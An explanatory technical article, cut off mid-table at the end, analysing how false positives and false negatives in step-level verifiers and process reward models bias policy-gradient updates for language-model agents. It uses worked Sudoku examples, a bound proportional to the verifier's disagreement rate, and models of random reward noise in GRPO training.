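# How errors in step-level verifiers bias policy gradients

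## What is a step-level verifier, and how does its score change an agent?

A step-level verifier is anything that scores an agent's individual actions during training. The agent here is a language model that works through a task over several turns. In each turn it takes an action, such as making a move in a game, calling a tool or sending a message, and sees the result before acting again. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores are the algorithm's only information about right and wrong, so if a verifier gives a bad move a good score, training makes that move more likely. The harm depends on how often this happens, which steps it affects, and which algorithm is used.

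### A Sudoku agent

An agent filling in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time illustrates all the parts of step-level verification. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on nine-by-nine puzzles with 40 blank cells and exactly one solution. At each turn, the prompt shows the current grid as text, and the model reasons before answering with one move, such as a 4 in row 1, column 3.

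The current grid is the state, $s$, and the move is the action, $a$. A state and the action taken in it make one step. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the language model, with parameters $\theta$, treated as a rule that gives each possible action in each state a probability. A run from the first blank to the end of the game is a trajectory. A reward is a number assigned to a step or a trajectory during training.

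The model produces tokens (fragments of words), and a single move, or turn, takes many of them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) treats this as two nested decision problems, one over turns and one over the tokens inside a turn. A step-level verifier scores the turn as a whole, not its individual tokens.

### From a score to an update

The policy gradient is the rule that turns rewards into parameter changes. For each sampled action, the algorithm works out which small change in the parameters would make that action more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. The direction is the gradient of the log-probability of the action. Statisticians call it the score function, a name that has nothing to do with the verifier's score. Averaged over states and actions, the update is

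$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of a step and $d$ is the distribution of states.

$J$ is a sum over states and actions of $d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$. Only the middle factor depends on $\theta$, and by the chain rule its gradient equals $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ makes the sum an average over actions sampled from the policy, so we can estimate it without enumerating every possible action. The verifier's score enters the formula only as a number, so we don't need to differentiate the verifier, but any error in the score enters the formula too.

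Yuan and colleagues hold the distribution of states fixed in this formula, so it leaves out how each move in a real game changes which grids come up later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives a version for whole trajectories, which replaces $r(s,a)$ with the total reward of the run and sums the score functions of all its steps.

Suppose the policy fills one cell with the right digit, 4, with probability 0.6 and a wrong digit, 7, with probability 0.4, and that a single parameter (a logit) controls the choice. The score function is then 0.4 for the 4 and −0.6 for the 7. If the verifier gives the 4 a reward of 1 and the 7 a reward of 0, the expected update is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, towards the 4. If the rewards are swapped, the expected update is −0.24, equally large but towards the 7. If both digits get a reward of 1, their contributions cancel, and on average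 the agent learns nothing from this cell.

In practice algorithms rarely use the raw reward. They first subtract a baseline $b(s)$, for instance the average reward in that state, so that only better-than-usual actions get a positive push. This leaves the expected update alone as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. An action's probability times its score function is the gradient of that probability, so the baseline's average contribution is $b(s)$ times the gradient of the total probability of all actions:

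$$b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so subtracting the same baseline from every action's reward leaves the expected update unchanged. In the toy case, a baseline of 0.6 turns the rewards into 0.4 and −0.6, and the expected update is still 0.24. The baseline is used because it reduces the variance of a single sampled update, here from about 0.038 to about 0.010.

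The same identity implies that if a faulty verifier adds an equal bonus to every action in a given state, the expected update does not change, however large the bonus. Only differences between the scores of actions in the same state can affect the expected update.

### Rewarding the end or the steps

An agent gets the simplest reward only at the end of the task, 1 if it solved the puzzle and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward measures what we want, but it carries little information. An agent that fills one of 40 cells wrongly gets the same 0 as an agent that fills all 40 wrongly, and in both cases the 0 applies to every move.

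The credit-assignment problem is working out which actions deserve credit or blame, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. One software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With a single reward at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed run gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it. When a run succeeds by luck, the reward reinforces its mistakes.

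The expected value of the outcome gradient is still the true gradient of the success rate, and enough trajectories would distinguish the blunders from the good moves. But this can take a very large number of trajectories, and as *My FAULT* (2026) points out, a group-relative algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed.

With a step reward, the agent receives a score at every turn. In the Sudoku case, each of the 39 good moves gets a 1 and the bad one gets a 0, even though the puzzle ends unsolved. However, the verifier has to be right 40 times per game, whereas the outcome check had to be right only once, and someone has to decide what counts as a correct step.

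The literature uses the name "process reward model" for two common kinds of step-level verifier. Both are learned models that score intermediate steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, says that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model predicting the chance of eventual success is a value model. Choudhury, however, defines the process reward model for agents as the expected future reward after taking an action in a state. A correct line of algebra that leads nowhere would therefore score well under the first definition but poorly under the second.

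We count a verifier's errors against an oracle verifier, which defines which steps are right. A false positive is a wrong step that the verifier in use accepts, and a false negative is a right step that it rejects. The gradient bias is the difference between the expected updates under the verifier in use and under the oracle. For a yes/no verifier, the size of this bias is at most a constant times the share of steps on which the two verifiers disagree.

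### Where step scores come from

A step can be scored without judging its content, by checking how often it leads to a correct answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method in which a second model, the "completer", finishes the task several times from a given step, and the share of correct finishes estimates how good the step was. Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions per step on mathematics problems and, in one version, labelled a step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer.

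That rule can mislabel both wrong and right steps. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, so the step usually gets a "correct" label. If a right step leaves a hard problem that the completer also solves one time in five, the rule rejects that step 17% of the time. The step's correctness affects the label only by changing how easily this completer can finish.

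In Sudoku, the errors tend to go the other way, toward scores that are too low. A wrong digit that stays on the grid rules out success, so continuations cannot overrate it, but a weak model completing the puzzle will fail from many good positions. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues used a method of this kind that estimated each state's value from 100 continuations, with the policy's extended reasoning switched off, and rewarded each move by the change in estimated value. When the chance of success is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 7. That is probably more than a single correct digit adds to the chance of success.

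Continuations take a lot of computation, so many developers train a process reward model to predict the label directly. Labels come from people, automated methods or both, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). *StepWiser* (2025) notes that having people label every step is generally impractical for large and varied datasets. Labels from continuations are easier to obtain but considerably noisy, according to *SCAN* (2025), and a model trained on them can reproduce their errors. The model also makes errors of its own on steps unlike those in its training data. This matters more here than in most of machine learning because the policy changes during training, and the steps it takes change with it. Choudhury keeps each new policy close to the previous one because the reward model learned from the previous policy's trajectories and can be less accurate on trajectories unlike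 them.

Judge models don't need step labels. A developer prompts a general language model with the task and the agent's step and asks for a verdict. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) mentions one system that uses proprietary models this way on software-engineering steps, and another that checks web navigation against a structured list of subgoals. The typical worry is that a judge responds to how a step looks. One influential judging prompt, written for comparing chat answers and reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tells the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway judges. The boundary between judge models and process reward models is blurry, since *StepWiser* trains its judge on step labels based on verified final answers.

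Where a task has enough formal structure, the verifier can be a program that uses a rule or a solver to compute whether a step is right. A programmatic verifier's score does not depend on how the step is phrased, but it can still be wrong, usually because the rule checks a weaker condition than correctness or because the solver stopped searching too early. For example, a rule that checks a Sudoku digit only against its row, column and box will accept many digits that make the puzzle unsolvable.

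### Verifiable Process Rewards

Yuan and colleagues build their method, Verifiable Process Rewards, on programs of this kind. A verifier $\mathcal{V}(s,a)$ returns 1 if action $a$ is in the set of valid actions for state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and this number is the reward for the turn. The main task is computing this set, which they do differently for each of three games.

For Sudoku the method is constraint solving. Each puzzle has a unique solution grid $G^*$, and a move that puts digit $d$ in row $i$, column $j$ earns a 1 exactly when $G^*[i,j]=d$. (The caption of the paper's illustration describes the weaker check against row, column and box. The formula uses the full solution, and only the full solution makes the verifier exact.)

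For Tic-Tac-Toe, the verifier uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position, concentrating on promising moves, and estimates a value for each legal move. The default is 10,000 simulations per move, and the valid set contains the move with the highest estimate. All nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play, but nine estimates from a finite search will seldom tie, so the verifier is likely to accept one opening and reject others that are just as good.

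The third game, Minesweeper, hides information from the agent, so the verifier uses posterior inference to calculate the probability that each cell is mined. It considers every arrangement of mines consistent with the revealed cells and calculates the share that have a mine in that cell. The board is five by five with five mines, which gives 53,130 arrangements before any cell is revealed, few enough to list. A move earns a 1 if it reveals a cell with the lowest mine probability on the board or flags a cell that must contain a mine.

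The lowest probability may well be above zero, so a step can be right by this standard and still lose the game. The rule also accounts only for the risk of the next move, and a slightly riskier cell would sometimes reveal more. So even an exact oracle verifier's scores can differ from success at the task.

### Scores relative to a group

Yuan and colleagues feed these rewards into a variant of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO gets its baseline by comparison. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and converts each reward into an advantage:

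$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update then uses the advantage in place of the reward, and a clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the policy. With outcome rewards, every token in a response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards, which normalizes all the step scores in the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores from that point on.

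The group mean is not quite a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the action it is applied to. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this is harmless when only the mean is subtracted, because the result differs from using the mean of the other samples only by the factor $(G-1)/G$, which the learning rate absorbs. Their argument does not cover dividing by the standard deviation.

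Yuan and colleagues modify the original method by normalizing scores separately at each turn and basing a move's advantage only on its own score, not on the scores of later moves. Their group also consists of 128 trajectories from different starting positions, whereas the original method compares answers to one question. A move on a hard grid is therefore compared with moves on easy ones.

Because scores are normalized by group, an error on one step also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose eight attempts at the same cell produce six right digits and two wrong ones. With correct scores, each right digit gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If the verifier accepts one of the wrong digits, that digit's advantage rises to 0.38, the advantage of each right digit falls to 0.38, and that of the other wrong digit falls to −2.65.

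## How large can the bias be for a given rate of disagreement?

Without group normalization, the bias from a yes/no verifier has a simple upper limit, which Yuan and colleagues state as Proposition 2 of their paper. Take a fixed distribution of states, an oracle verifier $V^*$ and an approximate verifier $\hat V$, each returning 0 or 1. The disagreement rate $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps, sampled from the current policy, on which the two return different scores. Suppose also that the score function, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is never longer than some number $G$. Then the expected updates under the two verifiers, $\hat g$ and $g^*$, satisfy

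$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le G\,\bar\epsilon .$$

The left side is the length of the gradient bias vector. $G$ is the largest contribution that any single sampled step can make to the gradient, also measured as a vector length. Halving the disagreement rate halves the upper bound on the bias.

### A rule that accepts a wrong digit

Suppose an agent is filling one Sudoku cell and considers three digits, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only A belongs to the solution. B is already in the row. C breaks no visible rule but makes the puzzle unsolvable. The oracle compares the move with the solution and accepts only A. A verifier that needs less compute checks only the row, column and box, so it accepts both A and C. The two disagree only when the agent picks C, so the disagreement rate is 0.2.

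Let the policy be a softmax with one logit per digit, so it exponentiates the three logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all three. The score function for a digit is then the vector with 1 in that digit's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of the three probabilities.

| Digit | Probability | Score function | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | 0.616 |
| B | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | 0.883 |
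| C | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | 0.990 |

The longest of the three gives $G=0.990$. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the squared length, $1-2p+\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen action and the sum runs over all actions. The rarest action therefore always has the longest score function.

Under the oracle, only A earns a reward, so the expected update is 0.5 times A's score function, or (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). The verifier also rewards C, which adds 0.2 times C's score function and gives (0.15, −0.21, 0.06). Training with the verifier still raises A's logit, but by less, and also raises the logit of the wrong digit C. The two updates differ by (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16), which has length 0.198. This equals 0.990 × 0.2, the largest bias the proposition allows.

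### The proof

Both updates are averages over the same steps, so we can subtract one from the other inside the average:

$$\hat g-g^*=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(s,a)-V^*(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Wherever the verifiers agree, the first factor is zero and the step drops out. In the example A and B drop out, leaving C.

The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel and lengths never do. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) Hence

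$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat V(s,a)-V^*(s,a)|\;\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|\,\big].$$

Since both verifiers return only 0 or 1, the absolute difference is 1 on a disputed step and 0 on any other. Replacing the length of the score function by its maximum, $G$, then leaves

$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le G\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat V\ne V^*\}\big]=G\,\bar\epsilon .$$

The proof can overestimate the bias because it ignores cancellation and treats every disputed step as if it had the longest possible score function. Neither simplification affects the example, because there is only one disputed action, so nothing can cancel, and that action has the longest score function. In their appendix, Yuan and colleagues describe the general case, in which the score functions of all disputed steps have length $G$ and point in the same direction.

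### The limit is linear, but the bias need not be

Other faulty verifiers for the same cell fall short of the limit, some by a lot.

| Digits accepted | Disagreement rate | Limit | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.265 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.308 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.308 |
| C only | 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.445 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.616 |

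From the first row to the third, the disagreement rate grows by a factor of 2.5 and the bias by a factor of less than 1.6. The bias can be zero even when the disagreement rate is 100%. If every action in a state is wrong and the verifier accepts them all, it disagrees with the oracle on every step, but it adds the same bonus to each action, so the expected update doesn't change.

In the first version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues titled the proposition "Bias scales linearly with verifier error" and wrote that oracle error "propagates one-to-one into the gradient", but their proof establishes only an inequality. In the third version, from October 2026, they call the result a "linear upper bound" and say they are not claiming that the actual bias, or the agent's performance, changes linearly with disagreement. The later wording is right, and the difference matters when comparing verifiers,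 because a verifier with half the disagreement rate of another can have the larger bias if its errors all shift the gradient in the same direction.

The first version also includes the claim that the bias has no "horizon-dependent amplification". This holds for an average over steps drawn from a fixed distribution, but according to that version's appendix, summing over all the steps of a task may introduce a factor that depends on the task's length.

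### When the update must still help

A biased update can still improve the agent. For a small enough step size, moving the parameters along $\hat g$ changes the oracle objective (the share of steps that the oracle accepts) by the step size times the dot product $g^*\!\cdot\hat g$. Write $\hat g=g^*+b$, where $b$ is the bias. Then

$$g^*\!\cdot\hat g=\|g^*\|^2+g^*\!\cdot b\;\ge\;\|g^*\|\,\big(\|g^*\|-\|b\|\big).$$

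In the worst case the bias points directly against the exact gradient. Even then the product is positive as long as the bias is the shorter of the two. Proposition 2 limits the bias to $G\bar\epsilon$, so the update must improve the oracle objective whenever

$$G\,\bar\epsilon<\|g^*\| .$$

In the Sudoku cell, the exact gradient has length 0.308 and the limit on the bias is 0.198, so the condition holds. The worst-case gain is 0.034 per unit of step size. The actual gain is 0.063, compared with 0.095 with the oracle, so the agent loses about a third of its progress on this update by using the rule instead of the oracle. The guarantee holds here for disagreement rates up to about 31%, which is 0.308 divided by 0.990.

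If the condition fails, the bound can't rule out that the agent gets worse, but the agent may still improve. For example, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in group-normalized training, errors that depend only on whether a step is correct mainly slow learning, as long as the verifier accepts correct steps more often than incorrect ones.

The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. If the probability of A rises to 0.9 while those of B and C stay in the ratio 3 to 2, the exact gradient shrinks to 0.111, $G$ grows to 1.317, and the tolerable disagreement rate falls from 31% to 8.4%. When the probability of A is 0.99, the tolerable rate is 0.87%.

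These rates all sit a little below the agent's own error rate (50%, 10% and 1%), and there is a general reason for that. Imagine a verifier that accepts everything. Its expected update is zero, so its bias is the whole of the exact gradient, and it disagrees with the oracle on exactly the steps that the agent gets wrong. Applying Proposition 2 to this verifier gives

$$\|g^*\|\le G\times(\text{the agent's error rate}).$$

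The guarantee can therefore hold only while the verifier disagrees with the oracle less often than the agent makes mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of its moves right needs a verifier with a disagreement rate below 5%, and possibly far below. This requirement doesn't involve $G$, which is useful because $G$ is hard to determine.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive a related limit for GRPO with a reward for the final answer. The gradient is at most $2BT\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, $T$ the number of tokens in the response and $B$ a bound on the score function of one token. This too goes to zero as success becomes certain. (The square root comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales the bias as well.)

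The effect of the agent's improvement on the disagreement rate depends on the kind of error. False positives occur only on wrong steps, so they can't outnumber the agent's mistakes. When A has probability 0.99, the agent picks C 0.4% of the time, and the rule that accepts C still meets the condition. False negatives occur on right steps, which a good agent takes nearly all the time. A verifier that rejects 2% of right steps will therefore keep disagreeing with the oracle on about 2% of steps however good the agent becomes, and the guarantee no longer applies once the agent's error rate has fallen to 1%.

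Over a whole training run, a bias that doesn't shrink sets a floor on the error. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) study stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps along noisy gradient estimates, when those estimates are also biased. If the bias is always smaller than a fixed fraction of the exact gradient, the method can still reach the accuracy of unbiased training, but more slowly. If the bias has a constant size, they can guarantee only that the method reaches a region where the exact gradient is about as long as the bias. They show that this floor can't be lowered in general. In one of their examples, the exact gradient has length 1 and the bias has length 2 in the opposite direction, so every update moves further from the minimum.

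The Sudoku cell has such a floor. Suppose training with the rule has removed B, leaving A at 0.7 and C at 0.3. The rule now accepts everything the agent does, so the expected update is zero and learning stops. The exact gradient still has length 0.297, equal to $G\bar\epsilon$, and the agent keeps playing the wrong digit 30% of the time.

In this case the disagreement rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The proposition takes the rate at the current policy as given and doesn't predict how training will change it. That change can matter more than the starting rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, concludes that an error's frequency matters less than the policy's ability to discover it and trigger it again.

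### Graded scores

Many verifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and two such numbers will hardly ever agree exactly. The proof needs only one change. The absolute difference between the scores is no longer 0 or 1, so it stays in the formula:

$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le G\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)|\,\big].$$

The mean absolute error replaces the disagreement rate. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an inequality of the same form for errors in estimated action values. The constant in that inequality includes the number of available actions, so the bound would be useless for an agent that can write any message.

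A process reward model that gives every right step 0.9 and every wrong step 0.1 differs from the oracle on every step, but its mean absolute error is only 0.1. In the Sudoku cell, the limit on the bias is then 0.099. The actual bias is 0.062, and the update is 0.8 times the exact one.

The limit grows with the range of the rewards. In the third version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use rewards of 1, 0 and −1, so one error can change a score by 2, and the yes/no proposition covers only a special case of their own training. With rewards of 1 and −1, the limit becomes $2G\bar\epsilon$. The exact gradient also doubles, so the condition for guaranteed improvement stays the same.

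Mean absolute error can also overstate the bias. A model that scores every step 0.3 too high has a mean absolute error of 0.3 but adds no bias to the gradient. The inequality still holds if, before averaging, we subtract from the errors any amount that depends only on the state. This helps with learned models, whose scores may shift up or down on hard states without changing the order of the actions.

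Graded rewards also allow errors that help in the long run. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a softmax policy with fixed features, one prompt and exact gradients, and divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Errors on outputs that are very improbable at the start have a negligible effect, but the longer the training, the more improbable the outputs must be. Beneficial errors give mediocre outputs too low a score. A policy that often produces a mediocre output can drift towards it and stay near it for an arbitrarily long time, and the low score pushes the policy away.

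Suppose three outputs are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Correct scores change their logits by 0.10, 0.05 and −0.15 per unit of step size. If the verifier wrongly gives the middle output a 0, the changes are 0.16, −0.10 and −0.06. The true expected reward then rises more slowly at first, by 0.020 instead of 0.035, but the best output gains probability faster, and the middle output, initially the most likely, loses it. So even knowing the exact size of the bias at one update would not tell us whether training ends up better or worse.

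### What is G for a language model?

$G$ is quick to compute for three logits, but a language model has billions of parameters, and one step may be a message of a thousand tokens. The score function of the message is the sum of the score functions of its tokens. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) uses this decomposition to include response length in its analysis of training with verifiable rewards.

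*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) derives a worst-case bound. It assumes that each logit's gradient with respect to the parameters has norm at most $B$. The score function of one softmax choice is the chosen logit's gradient minus a weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so its norm is at most $2B$. For a sequence of $H$ choices, the norm is at most $2HB$. $G$ could therefore grow in proportion to the number of tokens in a step.

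Measured gradient norms grow more slowly than response length. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the average gradient norm of a model's log-likelihood per token was about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives norms of about 45,000 and 90,000 for the whole response. Four times the length therefore doubles the norm, as one would expect if the tokens' contributions pointed in largely unrelated directions. However, these are averages, and $G$ has to bound the norm for even the most extreme response.

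Numbers like 90,000 mean little on their own because they depend on how the model scales its parameters. The guarantee depends on the ratio of the exact gradient to $G$, which nobody can compute efficiently. Li and colleagues note that exact norms would take a separate backward pass for every token, which is too much computation, so they use the logit formula applied above to the Sudoku cell. By that measure, a token the model was nearly sure of has a score function close to zero, so a few surprising tokens account for most of the length.

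I guess the ratio is very small, far below the agent's error rate, because the exact gradient averages over many unlike states and messages, while $G$ comes from the single most extreme one. This averaging also shrinks the bias, unless the verifier's errors push the gradient in the same direction. For a language model, the proposition therefore supports the qualitative conclusion that reducing disagreement to zero removes the bias, but it doesn't show how much disagreement is safe.

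A somewhat better limit comes from stopping the proof one move earlier. Instead of the maximum, use the average length of the score function over the disputed steps alone:

$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le\bar\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|\;\big|\;\hat V\ne V^*\,\big].$$

For the verifier that rejects all three digits, the only disagreement is over A. The limit is then 0.5 × 0.616 = 0.308, which equals the exact bias, compared with the original limit of 0.495.

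### When no maximum exists

Some policies have no finite $G$. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, note that a bounded score function is a fair assumption for softmax policies whose logits have bounded gradients, but generally fails for Gaussian policies. Gaussian policies draw a continuous action, such as a steering angle, from a bell curve, and the score function gets longer as the action gets further from the mean. Its average squared length may still be finite. *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (2021) constructs another such policy, whose largest sampled score function keeps growing with the number of samples while the mean square stays bounded.

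For such policies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its factors, gives

$$\|\hat g-g^*\|\le\sqrt{\bar\epsilon}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|^2}.$$

The square root makes this limit much weaker at low disagreement rates. Cutting the rate by a factor of 100 lowers the limit only by a factor of 10. In the Sudoku cell, the mean squared length is 0.62, so the limit is 0.447 × 0.787 = 0.352. This is above the exact gradient's 0.308, so it no longer guarantees improvement, although the verifier and the agent are the same as before.

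The square-root bound is often much larger than the actual bias. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 1 whose only parameter is its mean, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the bias at 0.1 when the verifier errs on the highest 1% of actions. The actual bias is about 0.027, or 2.7 times the disagreement rate. If the verifier errs only on the highest 0.01%, the bias is about 4 times the disagreement rate, so the bias is still close to linear in the disagreement rate even though no $G$ exists.

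Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so the square-root bound from Cauchy–Schwarz is optional for them. It can still be the tighter bound when a few extreme messages make $G$ very large. If $G$ is ten times the root-mean-square length, the square-root bound is tighter at any disagreement rate above 1%.

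## Why do random errors mostly slow learning?

The limits above cover the worst case because they use only how often the verifier errs. When the errors are random, we can calculate the bias exactly. Random here means that the verifier accepts every wrong step with the same probability $\rho^+$ (the false-positive rate) and rejects every right step with the same probability $\rho^-$ (the false-negative rate).

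### The exact bias

A right step then gets an average score of $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong step gets $\rho^+$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid s,a]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*(s,a),\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

$J$ is Youden's index, the rate at which the verifier accepts right steps minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. (The expected reward in the first section is also conventionally written $J$, but it is unrelated.) A perfect verifier has $J=1$, one that guesses by coin toss has $J=0$, and one that accepts wrong steps more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

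Putting this average score into the policy gradient gives two terms:

$$\hat g=\rho^+\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]+J\,g^*=J\,g^* .$$

The first term is zero because it gives every action the same bonus. This leaves the exact gradient, shortened by the factor $J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for whole answers.

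The bias therefore has length $(\rho^++\rho^-)\,\|g^*\|$. If the verifier flips right and wrong scores equally often, both rates equal the disagreement rate, and

$$\|\hat g-g^*\|=2\bar\epsilon\,\|g^*\| .$$

For this kind of verifier the bias really is linear in the disagreement rate, with a slope of twice the length of the exact gradient. In the Sudoku cell from the previous section, we can compare random flips with the rule that accepts C at the same disagreement rate:

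| | Oracle | Random flips | Rule accepting A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected update | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) | (0.15, −0.09, −0.06) | (0.15, −0.21, 0.06) |
| Length of bias | 0 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| Cosine with exact gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Gain per unit of step size | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.063 |

The rule turns the update by about 39 degrees, while random flips don't change its direction. On this one update, the rule gains slightly more than random flips do. But multiplying the step size by 1/0.6 makes up for the loss from random flips on average, while no change in step size can correct a wrong direction. Over a whole run, the rule leaves the agent playing C 30% of the time, whereas the randomly flipping verifier keeps pushing it towards A until no wrong digits are left.

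This also removes the floor on the error. When a verifier's errors are random, its bias is always the same fraction of the exact gradient, so the bias shrinks as the agent improves. Ajalloeian and Stich prove that training can still reach the accuracy of unbiased training in this case. The guarantee from Proposition 2 is much weaker than it needs to be here. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right and the verifier flips 20% of scores, the verifier makes errors twenty times as often as the agent, yet the expected update still points in exactly the right direction.

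The disagreement rate determines $J$ only when right and wrong steps are equally common. If 90% of an agent's steps are right, a verifier with a 5% disagreement rate could be rejecting 5.6% of right steps, which gives $J=0.94$, or accepting half of the wrong steps, which gives $J=0.5$.

Random errors also make individual updates noisier relative to their average. In the Sudoku cell with a baseline of 0.5, flipping 20% of the scores means we need about 5.6 times as many samples to estimate the average update with the same relative precision. On a fixed budget, this noise can greatly reduce accuracy even though the average update points in the right direction.

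### A model of the whole run

*Rate or Fate?* extends this from one update to a whole training run with GRPO. The model treats a prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering it, some right and some wrong. Let $w$ be the probability of a wrong answer. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong way,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. The fraction $J/\sigma$ is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. One factor of $w(1-w)$ comes from the score function, and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability.

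$J$ is the only factor that can change sign. If it is positive, wrong answers die out; if it is zero, the model only drifts randomly from sampling; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A prompt that the model never answers correctly stays unsolved in every case, because training has no correct answers to reinforce. So when $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which is the distinction between rate and fate in the paper's title.

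The slowdown can be severe, though. The paper's rule of thumb is that training time grows as $1/J$, so a $J$ of 0.5 doubles it. But that leaves out $\sigma$. Solving the equation for 20% random flips, starting from 50% wrong answers, gives these times relative to training with an exact verifier:

| Target share of wrong answers | Relative training time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 11 |

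With an exact verifier, $\sigma$ shrinks as mistakes become rare, so dividing by it amplifies the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep $\sigma$ above 0.4 here, which removes this amplification. Random errors therefore slow learning more for an agent that has to be very reliable than for one that only has to be decent.

Random errors can also change the final outcome of training, not just its speed, if training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward and the penalty then balance at a share of wrong answers above zero, and a lower $J$ raises that share. Both *Rate or Fate?* and El Mansouri and colleagues derive this.

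### The test on code generation

To test the model, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests judged each program, and the verdicts were then flipped independently at chosen rates. Each setting was run five times, with two epochs of training, groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. The accuracies below are for first attempts at 594 held-out problems, of which the starting model solved 12.8%.

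| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 8% |
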